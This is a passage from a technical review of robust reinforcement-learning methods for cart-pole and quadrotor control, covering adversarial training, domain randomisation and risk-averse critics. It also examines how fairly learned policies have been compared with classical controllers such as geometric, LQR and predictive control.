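Here *θ* and *φ_i* are the weights of the policy and of adversary *i*, and *κ* sets the adversaries' strength. In each episode, one adversary chosen at random at the start adds its action to the policy's. PPO then updates the policy on all episodes and each adversary on the episodes it took part in. The adversaries start from different random weights, and nothing else forces them to differ.

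Vinitsky and colleagues tested for overfitting by pairing policies with adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against one adversary did well against that adversary but badly against the others, while policies trained against three remained robust to all of them. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot with altered mass and friction, plain PPO scored 1,182 points, compared with 1,094 for training with one adversary and 2,039 for training with three. Scores fell with more than three adversaries, possibly because each adversary got a smaller share of a fixed amount of training.

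### Randomising the plant

Domain randomisation varies the plant at random instead of using an opponent. Before each episode, the program draws the plant's parameters, such as the pole length and cart mass, from ranges the designer has chosen. The policy then trains on that plant as usual, so training maximises the average return over those ranges, not the worst-case return.

On Vinitsky and colleagues' hopping robot, domain randomisation scored 2,662 points, well ahead of any adversarial method, although it was tested on the same ranges it had trained on. On a simulated two-legged runner, again tested over its training range, it scored 3,864 against 5,659 for plain PPO. The policy had specialised in slippery ground and did poorly elsewhere, which can happen when training maximises average reward. When Vinitsky and colleagues moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation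 became the most robust method. They suggest an earlier method, EPOpt, as a remedy because it trains only on the plants where the policy does worst.

### Averaging the worst returns

Risk-averse methods maximise CVaR, the average of the worst fraction *α* of returns, and need neither an adversary nor a list of parameters. The usual critic is a network that predicts the average return from a state and action. These methods replace it with one that predicts the whole distribution of returns.

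In Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, the critic assumes that returns follow a normal distribution and predicts its mean *Q* and variance *Υ*. The CVaR of a normal distribution is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = Q - \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\sqrt{\Upsilon}$$

where *φ* is the standard normal density and *Φ* its cumulative distribution. Their method, WCPG, draws a new *α* at the start of each training episode and feeds it to the policy as an extra input. A user can then choose how cautious the finished policy should be. In simulated left turns and motorway merges, a lower *α* led to fewer collisions and longer waits.

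Tang and colleagues and Glossop and colleagues both print the multiplier as *φ*(*α*)/*Φ*(*α*), which is correct for averaging the worst fraction *Φ*(*α*) of returns, not the worst fraction *α*. Code that followed the printed version would average the worst 54% of returns at *α* = 0.1 and the worst 84% at *α* = 1, so no setting would make training very cautious or fully risk-neutral.

RAAC drops the normal assumption. Its critic predicts the return *Z* at any percentile *τ*, and the method averages *K* predictions at random percentiles below *α*:

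$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Z(s,a;\tau_k), \qquad \tau_k \sim U(0,\alpha)$$

*Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced RAAC and a version that learns from a fixed dataset, and tested it on a toy car with a penalty for speeding. Later work mostly built on the dataset version, which *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) describes as the first risk-averse method of its kind.

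### Five waveforms on the cart-pole

In their main experiment, Glossop and colleagues compare PPO, SAC, RARL and RAP on the cart-pole. The table shows which method performed best for each disturbance waveform and entry point.

| Waveform | Force on the pole | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | no clear leader | RAP, narrowly | PPO at high noise |
| Step | RARL, narrowly | PPO | PPO |
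| Impulse | PPO | PPO, SAC and RARL, ahead of RAP | all barely affected |
| Sawtooth | RARL at small amplitudes | PPO, with SAC weakest | all fail quickly |
| Triangle | as for sawtooth | as for sawtooth | all fail even sooner |

PPO led or tied for the lead in seven of the 15 combinations, and an adversarial method did so in five. The authors conclude that the robust methods did not consistently do much better than the standard ones.

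All four methods tolerated action disturbances better than other types, partly because these disturbances enter through the same channel as the control input, so the motor can cancel them directly. PPO's return stayed close to ideal until the step disturbance on its actions reached about 5 N. A false observation has little effect if it lasts two time steps, but if it persists, the policy keeps correcting an error that does not exist.

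Glossop (2022) reports some different winners for the same tests in a blog post, *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*. RARL rather than RAP leads under white noise on the actions, and PPO rather than RARL leads under steps on the pole. The gaps between the adversarial methods and PPO are evidently small enough that their order changes between two accounts by the same researcher. The post ranks PPO first overall, RARL and SAC next, and RAP last.

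Glossop also explains that SAC sometimes scored well under strong disturbances because it failed quickly, and the score is divided by the number of steps completed. SAC's curves are therefore too high wherever episodes ended early.

### Why training with white noise barely helped

Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP for a million steps with various levels of white noise, then tested them at various levels. Policies trained without noise almost always did best, even in noisy tests. Training with noisy forces on the pole helped slightly when the test noise was also high, but doubling PPO's training time under these forces made the results worse. Training with noise on the actions made no difference until the noise reached certain high levels, where performance collapsed. Training with noise on the observations reduced scores to nearly zero.

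The authors suggest that the policy failed to learn the behaviour of the cart-pole and of the noise at once. For forces and actions, a standard result in control theory offers a simpler explanation. Take a linear plant with one state variable, *s*′ = *As* + *Bu* + *η*, where *u* is the command and *η* is white noise with variance *σ*². If the future cost of reaching *s*′ is *P* times its square, the expected cost is

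$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(As+Bu+\eta)^2\right] = P(As+Bu)^2 + P\sigma^2$$

In a linear system with a quadratic cost, white noise raises the expected cost by an amount the controller cannot change, so the best command is the same at every noise level. The cart-pole is nearly linear close to upright, so white noise on the forces gives the policy almost nothing new to learn and makes each training episode a less reliable guide to which actions work. The result holds only approximately here because the reward is an exponential of the quadratic cost.

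Plain PPO and SAC already explore by randomly varying their actions during training. This is in effect training with white noise on the actions, which may be another reason why adding more noise did not help.

Observation noise is different because a policy that reacts strongly to false readings pushes the cart unnecessarily, so the best policy under such noise should react more gently. A score near zero therefore suggests that training failed, or that the noise was too strong for any policy without memory.

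Changing the plant also changes the best policy. If *B* varies at random with variance *σ_B*², the expected cost gains a term *Pσ_B*²*u*², which depends on the command *u*. This is one reason to expect training with randomised parameters to help more than training with added noise.

### Wide randomisation on the cart-pole

Glossop and colleagues' supplement supports that expectation. They trained PPO with three ranges of pole length, pole mass and cart mass. The cart's mass, for example, is usually 1 kg, and it varied over 0.7–1.3 kg in the narrow range, 0.1–2 kg in the medium one and 0.1–4 kg in the wide one. The table gives the RMSE in each test.

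| Test | Plain PPO | Narrow | Medium | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cart-pole | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| All parameters × 1.5 | 17.27 | 11.38 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| All parameters × 8 | 6.88 | 6.13 | 5.06 | 3.64 |
| Noise on observations and actions | 2.53 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Taps on the pole | 20.58 | 9.99 | 2.35 | 1.51 |

With the cart-pole's parameters at 1.5 times their usual values, plain PPO lost control, while the policy trained with wide randomisation balanced the pole as well as plain PPO does on the usual cart-pole. Wide randomisation did somewhat increase the error on the usual cart-pole, though.

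A short calculation suggests why the narrow range was not enough. Suppose that a policy pushes the cart with a force of *k* newtons per radian of lean. The linearised equation for the pole then becomes

$$\ddot\theta = \lambda^2\left(1 - \frac{k}{(m_c+m_p)g}\right)\theta$$

The pole returns towards upright only if *k* is larger than (*m_c* + *m_p*)*g*. A heavier cart-pole therefore needs a stronger reaction to the same lean:

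| Training range or test plant | Largest total mass | Smallest workable *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cart-pole | 1.1 kg | 11 N per radian |
| Narrow range | 1.5 kg | 15 N per radian |
| Test at × 1.5 | 1.65 kg | 16 N per radian |
| Medium range | 2.5 kg | 25 N per radian |
| Wide range | 6 kg | 59 N per radian |
| Test at × 8 | 8.8 kg | 86 N per radian |

The policies succeeded exactly when their training had included plants at least as heavy as the test plant. These values are the minimum needed, and a policy may push harder, but the reward's penalty on effort discourages this in plain PPO.

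The training ranges of the medium and wide policies included 1.5 times scaling, so a plant scaled by that amount was not unfamiliar to them. The tests with taps and noise are better evidence of general robustness, because the randomised policies had trained with neither. A policy that pushes back harder would also recover faster from a tap. Glossop and colleagues suggest that wide randomisation may also help training more generally, by keeping the policy from fitting one plant too closely.

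In their tests, pole length also mattered more than pole mass. Longer poles caused more trouble than shorter ones, even though they fall more slowly. This may be because their swing is less damped. If a policy responds to both lean and turning speed with fixed strengths, the damping is proportional to *λ*. Doubling the pole's length reduces the damping by about 30%, so the pole swings further before it settles.

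### What the opponents and the risk measure added

The supplement also varies the strength of the adversaries. For RARL, where the adversary taps the pole, the RMSE came out as follows:

| Test | Plain PPO | RARL, strength 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cart-pole | 0.22 | 0.53 | 4.74 | 2.98 | 6.85 |
| Taps of up to 1 N | 20.1 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| All parameters × 1.5 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 18.0 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

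Training against the two strongest adversaries roughly halved the error under taps and cut it by about two thirds on the larger cart-pole, but the resulting policies could not reliably balance the usual cart-pole even without a disturbance. RMSE is a poor measure of performance once a policy has lost control, so a drop from 20 to 8 is weak evidence of robustness. The results fit Pinto and colleagues' warning about strong adversaries, but the error does not rise steadily with adversary strength, so luck in training probably plays a part.

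The adversaries in RAP, by contrast, seem to have had too little effect. RAP's error on the usual cart-pole stayed between 0.21 and 0.24 at every adversary strength, and its error under taps of up to 1 N stayed between 16 and 20, close to plain PPO's. Even against strong action noise, the kind of disturbance RAP trains with, only one of four RAP policies beat plain PPO, with an error of 0.256 against 0.264. If the strengths are in newtons, this is unsurprising, because plain PPO already withstood a steady 5 N error in its actions and RAP's adversaries were limited to 1 N.

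Glossop and colleagues propose training against a mixture of disturbances, because each adversarial method helped mainly against the kind of disturbance used in its training. The success of wide randomisation against taps suggests that the variety of training disturbances matters more here than whether they are adversarial, but they did not test a mixed adversary.

WCPG, one of the risk-averse methods, handled scaling and noise better than PPO, but its risk measure may not be the reason. At 1.5 times scaling, its RMSE was between 5.7 and 10.3, compared with 17.7 for PPO. Under noise on observations and actions, its RMSE was between 0.32 and 0.65, compared with 2.1 for PPO. It also beat randomised PPO under observation noise. However, with *α* = 1, which should mean no risk aversion, WCPG still scored 6.9 at 1.5 times scaling and had its best result under noise. WCPG is built on SAC, so a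 comparison with plain SAC would show what the risk measure added, but this table compares it only with PPO.

Even RAAC's best version, with *α* = 0.3, had an RMSE of 6.2 on the standard cart-pole and could not balance the pole. That makes it of no use on a larger pole, although its score of 4.7 at 1.5 times scaling is better than any WCPG result.

### The ranking changes on the quadrotor

The supplement repeats the comparison on a 2D quadrotor following a circle of radius 0.5 m. PPO, RARL and RAP learned to track the circle accurately, while PPO with randomised parameters learned slowly and levelled off at a higher error. In the disturbance tests, PPO with randomised parameters kept its advantage only on unusually light drones. RARL and RAP each beat plain PPO against the disturbance they had trained with, but otherwise these three methods behaved alike.

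Glossop and colleagues suspect that the randomisation ranges suited the quadrotor poorly. The two-legged runner shows how much a range can matter, but the tasks also differ more fundamentally in how mass affects the force they need. An upright cart-pole needs no force to stay balanced, whatever its mass, so the same strong reaction to leaning can work for every cart-pole. A hovering drone needs thrust equal to its weight, and a policy without memory cannot distinguish a heavy drone from a light one until the drone has drifted off its path.

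Suppose a policy adds 0.5 N of thrust for every metre the drone sinks below its target. A 27 g drone that is 20% heavier than expected needs an extra 0.053 N, so it settles about 11 cm too low, while one that is 20% lighter settles about 11 cm too high. Randomised training can strengthen the policy's reaction, but no choice of range will fully remove the offset unless the policy has memory or receives an estimate of the mass.

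On the quadrotor task, the order of WCPG and RAAC reversed. RAAC did better than WCPG under every disturbance and came close to the adversarial methods, while WCPG did worse than all the other methods except under large disturbances. The authors suggest that the quadrotor's returns do not follow a normal distribution, which RAAC's critic can represent and WCPG's cannot. They also note that WCPG kept changing *α* during training while RAAC kept it fixed. Either explanation could be right. But in both tasks, the weaker of the two methods had also trained badly without disturbances, so the reversal is better evidence of which method learns which task than of which resists disturbances.

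In tests that combined a changed drone mass with noise on the motor thrusts, errors were sometimes lower with more noise, most visibly for WCPG on light drones. The authors don't explain this, but it may result from how RMSE treats failures. A light drone has too much thrust and can climb far from the circle. Noise that tips it over would end the climb, and a drone lying on the ground near the circle has a smaller error than one that keeps flying away. Crash rates would show whether the noise improved control.

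### Does acting randomly make a policy robust?

Glossop and colleagues suggest that plain PPO may already have some built-in resistance to action disturbances. One candidate source is entropy regularisation, the bonus for acting randomly that SAC adds to its reward. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, explain how such a bonus could produce robustness. SAC maximises

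$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(r_t + \beta\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

where the entropy 𝓗 measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices and the temperature *β* sets the size of the bonus. If only *n* actions are safe in some state, a safe policy can earn an entropy of at most ln *n* there. In a grid world with four possible moves, this is 1.39 in the open and 1.10 next to a cliff, where one move is fatal. The policy therefore earns more by staying away from the edge, and an unexpected shove is then less likely to push it over.

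The argument assumes that unsafe actions are forbidden. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty for failure has almost the same effect as forbidding them, and that the most likely action is always safe once the penalty exceeds some finite value. The penalty must grow with the temperature, because a large enough entropy bonus outweighs any fixed penalty.

Researchers trained SAC policies without noise at several temperatures, then tested them for 100 episodes per setting, adding random noise to each policy's most likely action. In one task, a pendulum earned reward for leaning towards 40 degrees, an angle its weak motor could not hold, and failed beyond 90 degrees. Policies trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and survived stronger noise. A simulated hopping robot also withstood more noise at higher temperatures, but it moved more slowly, and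 some policies stood still.

Contrary to what this predicts, SAC did not resist action disturbances better than PPO on the cart-pole. It was the weakest method under sawtooth-wave disturbances to the actions, and it failed in Glossop's replay of a 4.5 N step, while PPO kept the pole up.

The two results are compatible. In Massiani and colleagues' pendulum task, the reward encouraged the pendulum to lean towards danger, and entropy counteracted this. In cart-pole balancing, the target is an upright pole in the middle of the track, which is already about as far from failure as the system can get, so entropy cannot move it anywhere safer. The effect should matter more for a quadrotor following a path close to a wall, where speed and safety conflict.

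### A 2026 method on the same simulator

*Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer approach on balancing and tracking versions of both tasks in *safe-control-gym*. The method extends existing safe learning algorithms, which maximise reward while limiting how often the controlled system breaks a constraint. In these tests, the pole had to stay within 0.2 radians of upright and the drone within a band of heights.

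During training, Fuz-RL adds noise of increasing strength to the next state, typically at ten levels, and estimates the state's value at each level. A small network sets the weight of each level. Wan and colleagues combine the estimates with a Choquet integral, a weighted average in which a group of levels can have more weight than its members' weights added together. They aim to account for disturbances that do more harm together than separately, without searching for the worst case.

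As described, the method may not capture interaction between levels. The network's weights pass through a softmax function, which makes them add up to 1. Under the paper's equation, the interaction is then zero and the integral becomes an ordinary weighted average. A proof in the appendix refers to a sigmoid function, which would allow an interaction, so readers would have to check the code to find out which function produced the results.

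Wan and colleagues added Fuz-RL to three algorithms: PPO-Lagrangian (PPOL), which penalises constraint violations with an adjustable weight; CUP, which makes conservative updates; and CPPO, which uses CVaR. They also compared Fuz-RL with RAMU, an existing robust and safe method. Each result is an average over ten episodes for each of ten seeds. The table shows average return and the share of constraint violations for two of the four tasks, and omits CPPO.

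| Task and method | Observation noise | Action disturbance | Changed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole balancing: PPOL | 45, 40% | 99, 27% | 87, 27% |
| with Fuz-RL | 47, 34% | 102, 24% | 93, 22% |
| CUP | 32, 29% | 42, 30% | 50, 30% |
| with Fuz-RL | 40, 26% | 87, 23% | 74, 25% |
| RAMU | 35, 49% | 86, 28% | 86, 20% |
| Quadrotor tracking: PPOL | 218, 48% | 104, 81% | 203, 58% |
| with Fuz-RL | 200, 28% | 99, 64% | 194, 38% |
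| CUP | 151, 4% | 67, 37% | 152, 12% |
| with Fuz-RL | 175, 4% | 112, 33% | 168, 12% |
| RAMU | 176, 5% | 61, 53% | 123, 31% |

Fuz-RL raised the average return in 31 of the 36 comparisons with the unmodified algorithms. It lowered the violation rate in 29, left it unchanged in five and raised it in two. Some gains in return are large, such as CUP's rise from 42 to 87 under action disturbances on the cart-pole. Others are well within the noise, such as PPOL's rise from 45 to 47, with standard deviations of 28 and 25.

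On the quadrotor, the benefit of Fuz-RL depended on the base algorithm. With Fuz-RL, PPOL had a somewhat lower return but broke the height limit less often, while CUP had a higher return and was at least as safe. PPOL without Fuz-RL had the highest return of any method under observation noise and changed parameters, but it broke the height limit about half the time.

The size of the disturbances is uncertain. The main text gives observation noise with a standard deviation of up to 1, while the appendix gives up to 0.1. The smaller value is more plausible, since noise of 1 radian would be five times the lean the constraint allows. The action disturbance goes up to 1 in either direction and lasts 80 time steps before fading, so it is closer to a step disturbance than to the impulse of Glossop and colleagues, which lasts two time steps. The appendix also limits the cart-pole's control input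 to 1. If both are in the same units, countering the largest disturbances would take all the available control input, and no method could have resisted them.

Wan and colleagues found that Fuz-RL worked best with 5 to 15 noise levels, and they acknowledge that it scales poorly to systems with many state variables. They did not compare it with RARL, RAP or PPO with wide randomisation, so it is unknown whether Fuz-RL would beat the method that did best on Glossop and colleagues' cart-pole task.

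## Comparing learned controllers with classical ones fairly

Glossop and colleagues compared learned policies only with each other, so their results do not show whether a good classical controller would have resisted the same disturbances better. Testing this fairly is hard because researchers prepare the two kinds of controller differently. They train a policy on millions of simulated steps of the task it will face in the test. The classical controller is often the one in the drone's firmware, or one that an engineer adjusted by hand until it flew well enough. In Huang's wind tests, the geometric controller tuned for the drone beat the learned policies, while the PID controller with another drone's gains did far worse, so classical control could have ranked first or last in that study depending on how it was tuned.

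### What has to be equal

A comparison can favour one side in at least eight ways:

| Condition | Example of an unfair comparison |
|---|---|
| Objective | One controller minimises position error alone, and the other also saves effort |
| Tuning effort | Researchers search for good training settings but keep the default classical gains |
| Data | The policy trains on fast paths, while the classical gains come from hovering |
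| Future path | One controller receives the next points on the path, and the other only the current target |
| Model of the plant | One controller has the true mass, and the other a wrong mass or none |
| Actuator model | One design allows for motor lag, and the other assumes instant thrust |
| Control rate | One controller corrects errors 100 times a second, and the other 25 times |
| Computing time | The simulator pauses while a slow controller finishes its calculation |

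For a fair comparison, both controllers must also control the same plant. *NanoBench* (2026), a benchmark for very small quadrotors, tests PID and geometric control in real flight but tests learned controllers in a simulator learned from data, so it reports the two sets of results separately.

Differences between the controllers' objectives are easy to overlook. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), a simulated Crazyflie moved through a series of target positions. PPO overshot by 49.9%, compared with 17% for LQI, which is LQR with an integral term. But PPO's largest command was a third of LQI's. Part of the overshoot may therefore come from how control effort was weighted against tracking error in each design, and a different reward might have reduced it.

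Unequal knowledge of the plant can have a larger effect. Vaidya and Keshavan (2025), in *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy to fly drones of very different sizes. The policy estimates the drone's properties from the last 50 time steps. The baseline, a model predictive controller, had the same one-second view of the path but a fixed and incorrect model. On four simulated paths, the policy's RMSE was 1.2 to 2.0 cm and the predictive controller's was 3.4 to 16.0 cm. When the predictive controller had the true model and flew without noise or wind, its error fell to between 0.2 and 0.5 cm. The experiment is good evidence for estimating the drone's properties in flight, but weak evidence for choosing learning over predictive control, because a predictive controller can estimate those properties too.

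The choice of classical controller also affects the comparison. In *Crazyflow*, Schuck, Rath and colleagues (2026) flew a real Crazyflie along a looping path at two speeds. PPO's error was up to 74% lower than a geometric controller's. Compared with a nonlinear predictive controller that used a model fitted to flight data, PPO had a lower error on the fast lap (14.7 mm against 19.0 mm) but a higher one on the slow lap (15.9 mm against 14.2 mm). A policy trained with exact gradients from the simulator had the lowest errors, 8.7 mm on the slow lap and 11.8 mm on the fast one.

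### The comparison in safe-control-gym

By 2022, Yuan and colleagues had used *safe-control-gym* to plot classical and learned controllers on the same axes. PPO and SAC started with no model, while GP-MPC, a predictive controller that learns from data, started with a model whose parameters were far too high. GP-MPC still ended up moving the cart-pole almost exactly as an LQR controller with the correct parameters did.

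GP-MPC needed at most about a tenth as much data as PPO and SAC to reach its best performance. Yuan and colleagues attribute this largely to the model it starts with, so the result is stronger evidence of how much data a rough model can save than of which learning method is better. After enough training, PPO and SAC balanced the cart-pole about as accurately as GP-MPC, and PPO also matched it on the quadrotor. LQR followed the quadrotor's path rather poorly, because its linear model is inaccurate in fast manoeuvres.

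Yuan and colleagues then changed the pole's length. LQR and GP-MPC lost less performance than the model-free policies, perhaps because even an inexact model helps a controller work on similar plants. Randomising the pole length in training made PPO more robust. RAP, which had been trained against disturbances to its actions, performed well with noise on the control input but less well with a changed pole length.

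Under input noise, the model-based controllers had no clear advantage. The paper describes LQR and GP-MPC as "no less resilient" than PPO or RAP, but the authors probably meant "no more resilient", because the sentence begins with "However" and leads into an explanation of GP-MPC's weak result. GP-MPC's score is hard to interpret in any case because its control rate was lower.

These results are best treated as a demonstration of the software. Yuan and colleagues point out that the controllers optimised different objectives and had different prior knowledge. They add that firm comparisons would need careful tuning, which they did not attempt in full.

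### Three advantages for the learned policy

Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, looked for such inequalities in 12 earlier papers on quadrotor tracking. For each controller, they checked whether the researchers had optimised it for the task's objective, whether that optimisation used moving paths, and whether the controller received information about the path ahead.

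Only four of the papers compared a learned policy with a classical controller directly: *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (2019), *DATT* (2023), *The Power of Input* (2024) and *Learning to Fly in Seconds* (2024). The survey's findings come down to this:

| Papers | Classical controller had | Learned policy had |
|---|---|---|
| *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real*, *The Power of Input*, *Learning to Fly in Seconds* | none of the three | optimisation only |
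| *DATT* | partial information about the path ahead | all three |
| Three papers on learned policies | no such controller tested | all three |
| Three papers on model-based control | moving paths and the path ahead | no policy tested |
| Two papers on tuning PID controllers | optimisation and moving paths, and in one case partial information about the path ahead | no policy tested |

The survey supports a narrower criticism than the paper's summary suggests. In three of the four direct comparisons, neither controller had trained on moving paths or could see the path ahead, so optimisation was the only one of the three advantages that the policy had. Only the *DATT* comparison was unequal in all three respects.

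Kunapuli and colleagues then measured what each inequality is worth. Their simulated drone carried a rigid arm, and the task was to move the tip of the arm along smooth random curves while also turning to a set heading. They trained a policy with PPO on 200 million steps, using a reward that amounts to

$$r = 15\,e^{-\lVert e_p\rVert/\delta} - 4\,|e_\psi| - 0.05\,\lVert e_v\rVert - 0.01\,\lVert e_\omega\rVert$$

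where the errors *e* are in position, heading, velocity and turning rate. The tolerance *δ* shrank from 0.8 to 0.1 m during training, so the policy first learned to get near the path and then to follow it closely.

The geometric controller has 12 gains, but symmetry leaves only eight to tune. Kunapuli and colleagues chose them by Bayesian optimisation, an automatic search that uses earlier results to pick the next values to try. The search used the same reward as the policy's training. Both controllers received the next 10 points on the path.

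A geometric controller uses these points to work out how the target will accelerate. The first step of its calculation is

$$a_{\text{des}} = -K_p\,e_p - K_v\,e_v + g\,\mathbf{z} + \ddot p_d$$

where *a*_des is the acceleration that the thrust should produce, *K_p* and *K_v* are gains, **z** points upwards and *p̈_d* is the target's acceleration. The last term is called feedforward. Without it, the controller reacts only after an error has appeared. For a target that swings a distance *A* either side of a centre at frequency *ω*, an ideal drone would then swing off the path by

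$$\frac{A\,\omega^2}{\sqrt{(K_p-\omega^2)^2 + (K_v\,\omega)^2}}$$

With gains of 6 and 4, a controller tracking a target that swings 1 m either way every 5.5 seconds has an error of 20 cm. Adding feedforward reduces the error to zero in this ideal case.

The experiment shows the same pattern. The corrected policy had a position RMSE of 0.117 m over 1,000 flights. The table shows the policy's apparent advantage over the geometric controller when that controller lacks one of the corrections.

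| Geometric controller | RMSE | Policy's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| All corrections | 0.136 m | 0.019 m |
| Gains tuned by hand | 0.167 m | 0.050 m |
| Gains tuned on hovering | 0.153 m | 0.036 m |
| No information about the path ahead | 0.318 m | 0.201 m |
| Integral term instead of feedforward | 0.350 m | 0.233 m |

Missing path information exaggerates the policy's lead more than tenfold, and poor tuning exaggerates it two- or threefold. The integral term did not help because it removes constant errors, while the error on a curved path keeps changing direction. Kunapuli and colleagues also suggest that the term was sensitive to its automatically tuned gain.

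The policy also tracks less accurately without this help. Its RMSE rose to 0.172 m when it trained only on hovering and to 0.406 m when it wasn't given the path ahead. The second error is larger than the geometric controller's without the same information, so a study that withheld the path from both would have ranked the geometric controller first.

### What the corrected comparison found

| Vehicle and controller | Average reward (maximum 15) | Position RMSE | Heading RMSE |
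|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quadrotor, policy | 14.20 | 0.119 m | 0.27 rad |
| Plain quadrotor, geometric | 13.45 | 0.158 m | 0.48 rad |
| With arm, policy | 13.62 | 0.118 m | 0.49 rad |
| With arm, geometric | 13.79 | 0.136 m | 0.41 rad |

Kunapuli and colleagues' conclusion that geometric control does better on the reward, reversing earlier claims, holds only for the drone with the arm. On the plain quadrotor, which most other studies use, the learned policy led on all three measures. The paper reports the spread between flights, not between training runs.

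The two controllers differ more clearly in their position error over time than in their average error. Each flight started up to half a metre from the path along each axis. The policy closed most of that gap faster, but then stayed slightly off the path. The geometric controller recovered more slowly, but its typical error went to zero.

RMSE combines the initial transient with the steady-state error, so the length of the test can determine which controller scores better. Suppose both controllers start 0.5 m off. The geometric controller's error decays to zero with a time constant of 0.6 seconds, while the learned policy's error decays twice as fast but settles at 4 cm. The policy has the lower RMSE only in flights shorter than about 20 seconds.

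A fast response helps in some tasks. Kunapuli and colleagues threw simulated balls for the drone's arm to catch. With 0.79 seconds to reach the ball, the policy caught 65% and the geometric controller 30%. With 1.99 seconds, the figures were 99% and 97%. A second policy, which received only the drone's centre of mass, as the geometric controller does, caught 72% of the fastest balls. This suggests that the geometric controller's slower response probably comes from its structure, not from missing information about the arm.

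### Which of these tests included disturbances

Apart from the offset at the start of each flight, the main comparison measures nominal performance. Two further experiments address robustness. In the first, the drone's mass, resistance to turning and thrust varied within a 20% range. Even without randomised training, the policy still had a lower RMSE than the geometric controller, at 0.124 m against 0.163 m. Each controller's error grew by only 5 mm, but the geometric controller lost more reward, at 1.4 points against 0.9.

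Kunapuli and colleagues also tuned the geometric controller on randomised drones, the classical counterpart of domain randomisation. A 20% range barely helped the controller, and a 40% range raised its RMSE to 0.216 m but lowered the policy's to 0.113 m. The geometric controller has only eight gains, which limits how well it can adapt to many drones at once, while a neural network can respond differently in different states.

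The second experiment added motor lag and thrust limits:

| Controller | Designed without motor effects | Designed with them |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.856 m | 0.164 m |
| Geometric | 0.234 m | 0.183 m |

The policy had learned to switch its commands abruptly between extremes, which works only if the motors respond immediately. The geometric controller was much more robust to this mismatch, although it had been less accurate on both vehicles without motor effects. When the policy was trained with motor effects, it was again slightly more accurate. A researcher could therefore make either approach look more robust by choosing which actuator model to train with.

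These experiments all ran in simulation, without wind or pushes, so they do not show which kind of controller would do better on the disturbances in the earlier sections.

### Tuning reorders classical controllers too

In *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026) tested only classical controllers, so their results are not evidence for or against learned controllers. The results show how much a ranking can change even when the types of controller stay the same.

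A simulated 0.47 kg drone followed a figure of eight for 20 seconds. Its mass, inertia and thrust differed from what the controllers assumed, and a side force pushed it for six seconds in each flight. Each controller first flew with fixed default settings. Dao and colleagues then tried 12 settings per controller, the default and 11 others, on separate practice flights, and tested the best on the original 50 random drones and disturbances. Later they repeated the test on 50 new ones with up to 48 settings. These are the average RMSEs in metres:

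| Controller | Default | Best of 12 | Best of 12, new flights | Best of 48, new flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding mode | 1.105 | 0.115 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| PID | 0.372 | 0.226 | 0.231 | 0.223 |
| LQR | 0.300 | 0.238 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| Predictive, path ahead known | – | – | 0.268 | 0.249 |
| Geometric | – | – | 0.341 | 0.345 |
| Predictive, path ahead unknown | 0.396 | 0.377 | 0.370 | 0.351 |

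Sliding-mode control went from last to first. It combines the position and velocity errors into one quantity, *s* = *e_v* + *Λe_p*, and pushes *s* towards zero. If *s* stays at zero, the position error decays at rate *Λ*. The switching gain, which is the maximum size of the corrective push, explains both the poor default result and the improvement.

If a drone produces 20% less thrust per kilogram than the controller assumes, the controller must command an extra 2.45 m/s² of upward acceleration to hold the drone's height. The default vertical gain was 1.8 m/s², so the drone would sink at about 0.26 m/s and end the flight 5 m too low. The tuned gain of 4.01 m/s² would be enough. A few badly mismatched drones could therefore produce most of the default controller's average error.

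Of the other controllers, PID has an integral term to remove a steady error, while the LQR, predictive and geometric controllers do not. The geometric controller also lacked the turning-rate feedforward that Kunapuli and colleagues include. Its poor result here is therefore evidence about this version and does not contradict their result.

Information about the path ahead helped predictive control, as it did in Kunapuli and colleagues' tests. Without it, the controller plans as though the target will stand still, so it lags behind. Adding this information reduced the average error by 0.10 m on the new flights, and from 0.169 to 0.003 m on a separate smooth move between two points.

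### Commands that arrive too late

In this study, predictive control had 20 milliseconds to calculate each command. The typical calculation took about 2 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% took at least 32 to 102 milliseconds on a desktop computer, depending on the version of the controller. An ordinary simulation doesn't reveal these delays because it pauses until each calculation finishes.

Dao and colleagues recorded the real calculation times for four versions of the controller during a 2.9 m jump in the target position. All four completed the run when commands took effect instantly. The researchers then replayed the delays, so that the drone kept its previous command whenever a new one was late. The drone lost control in three of the four runs, including one in which only 13 of 178 commands were late. With delays measured on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, all four runs failed.

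The solver improves its answer step by step, and lowering its limit from 4,000 steps to 100 kept every calculation under 8 milliseconds. All 12 replays on the Raspberry Pi then succeeded. When the solver reached the limit without an acceptable answer, an LQR controller took over. With a limit of 400, one version still missed deadlines and failed in two of three replays.

These runs cover one manoeuvre, and the recorded delays could not change in response to the drone's new motion. They still matter for comparisons with learned policies, because a policy network does the same amount of arithmetic at every step and so has no such slow cases. A simulation that ignores computing time therefore gives predictive control an advantage that it may lose on a real drone.

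### A checklist for reporting

Dao and colleagues recommend that every comparison of quadrotor controllers report:

1. the tuning budget, the range of settings searched and the data used to choose among them, for each method;
2. what each controller knows about the path ahead;
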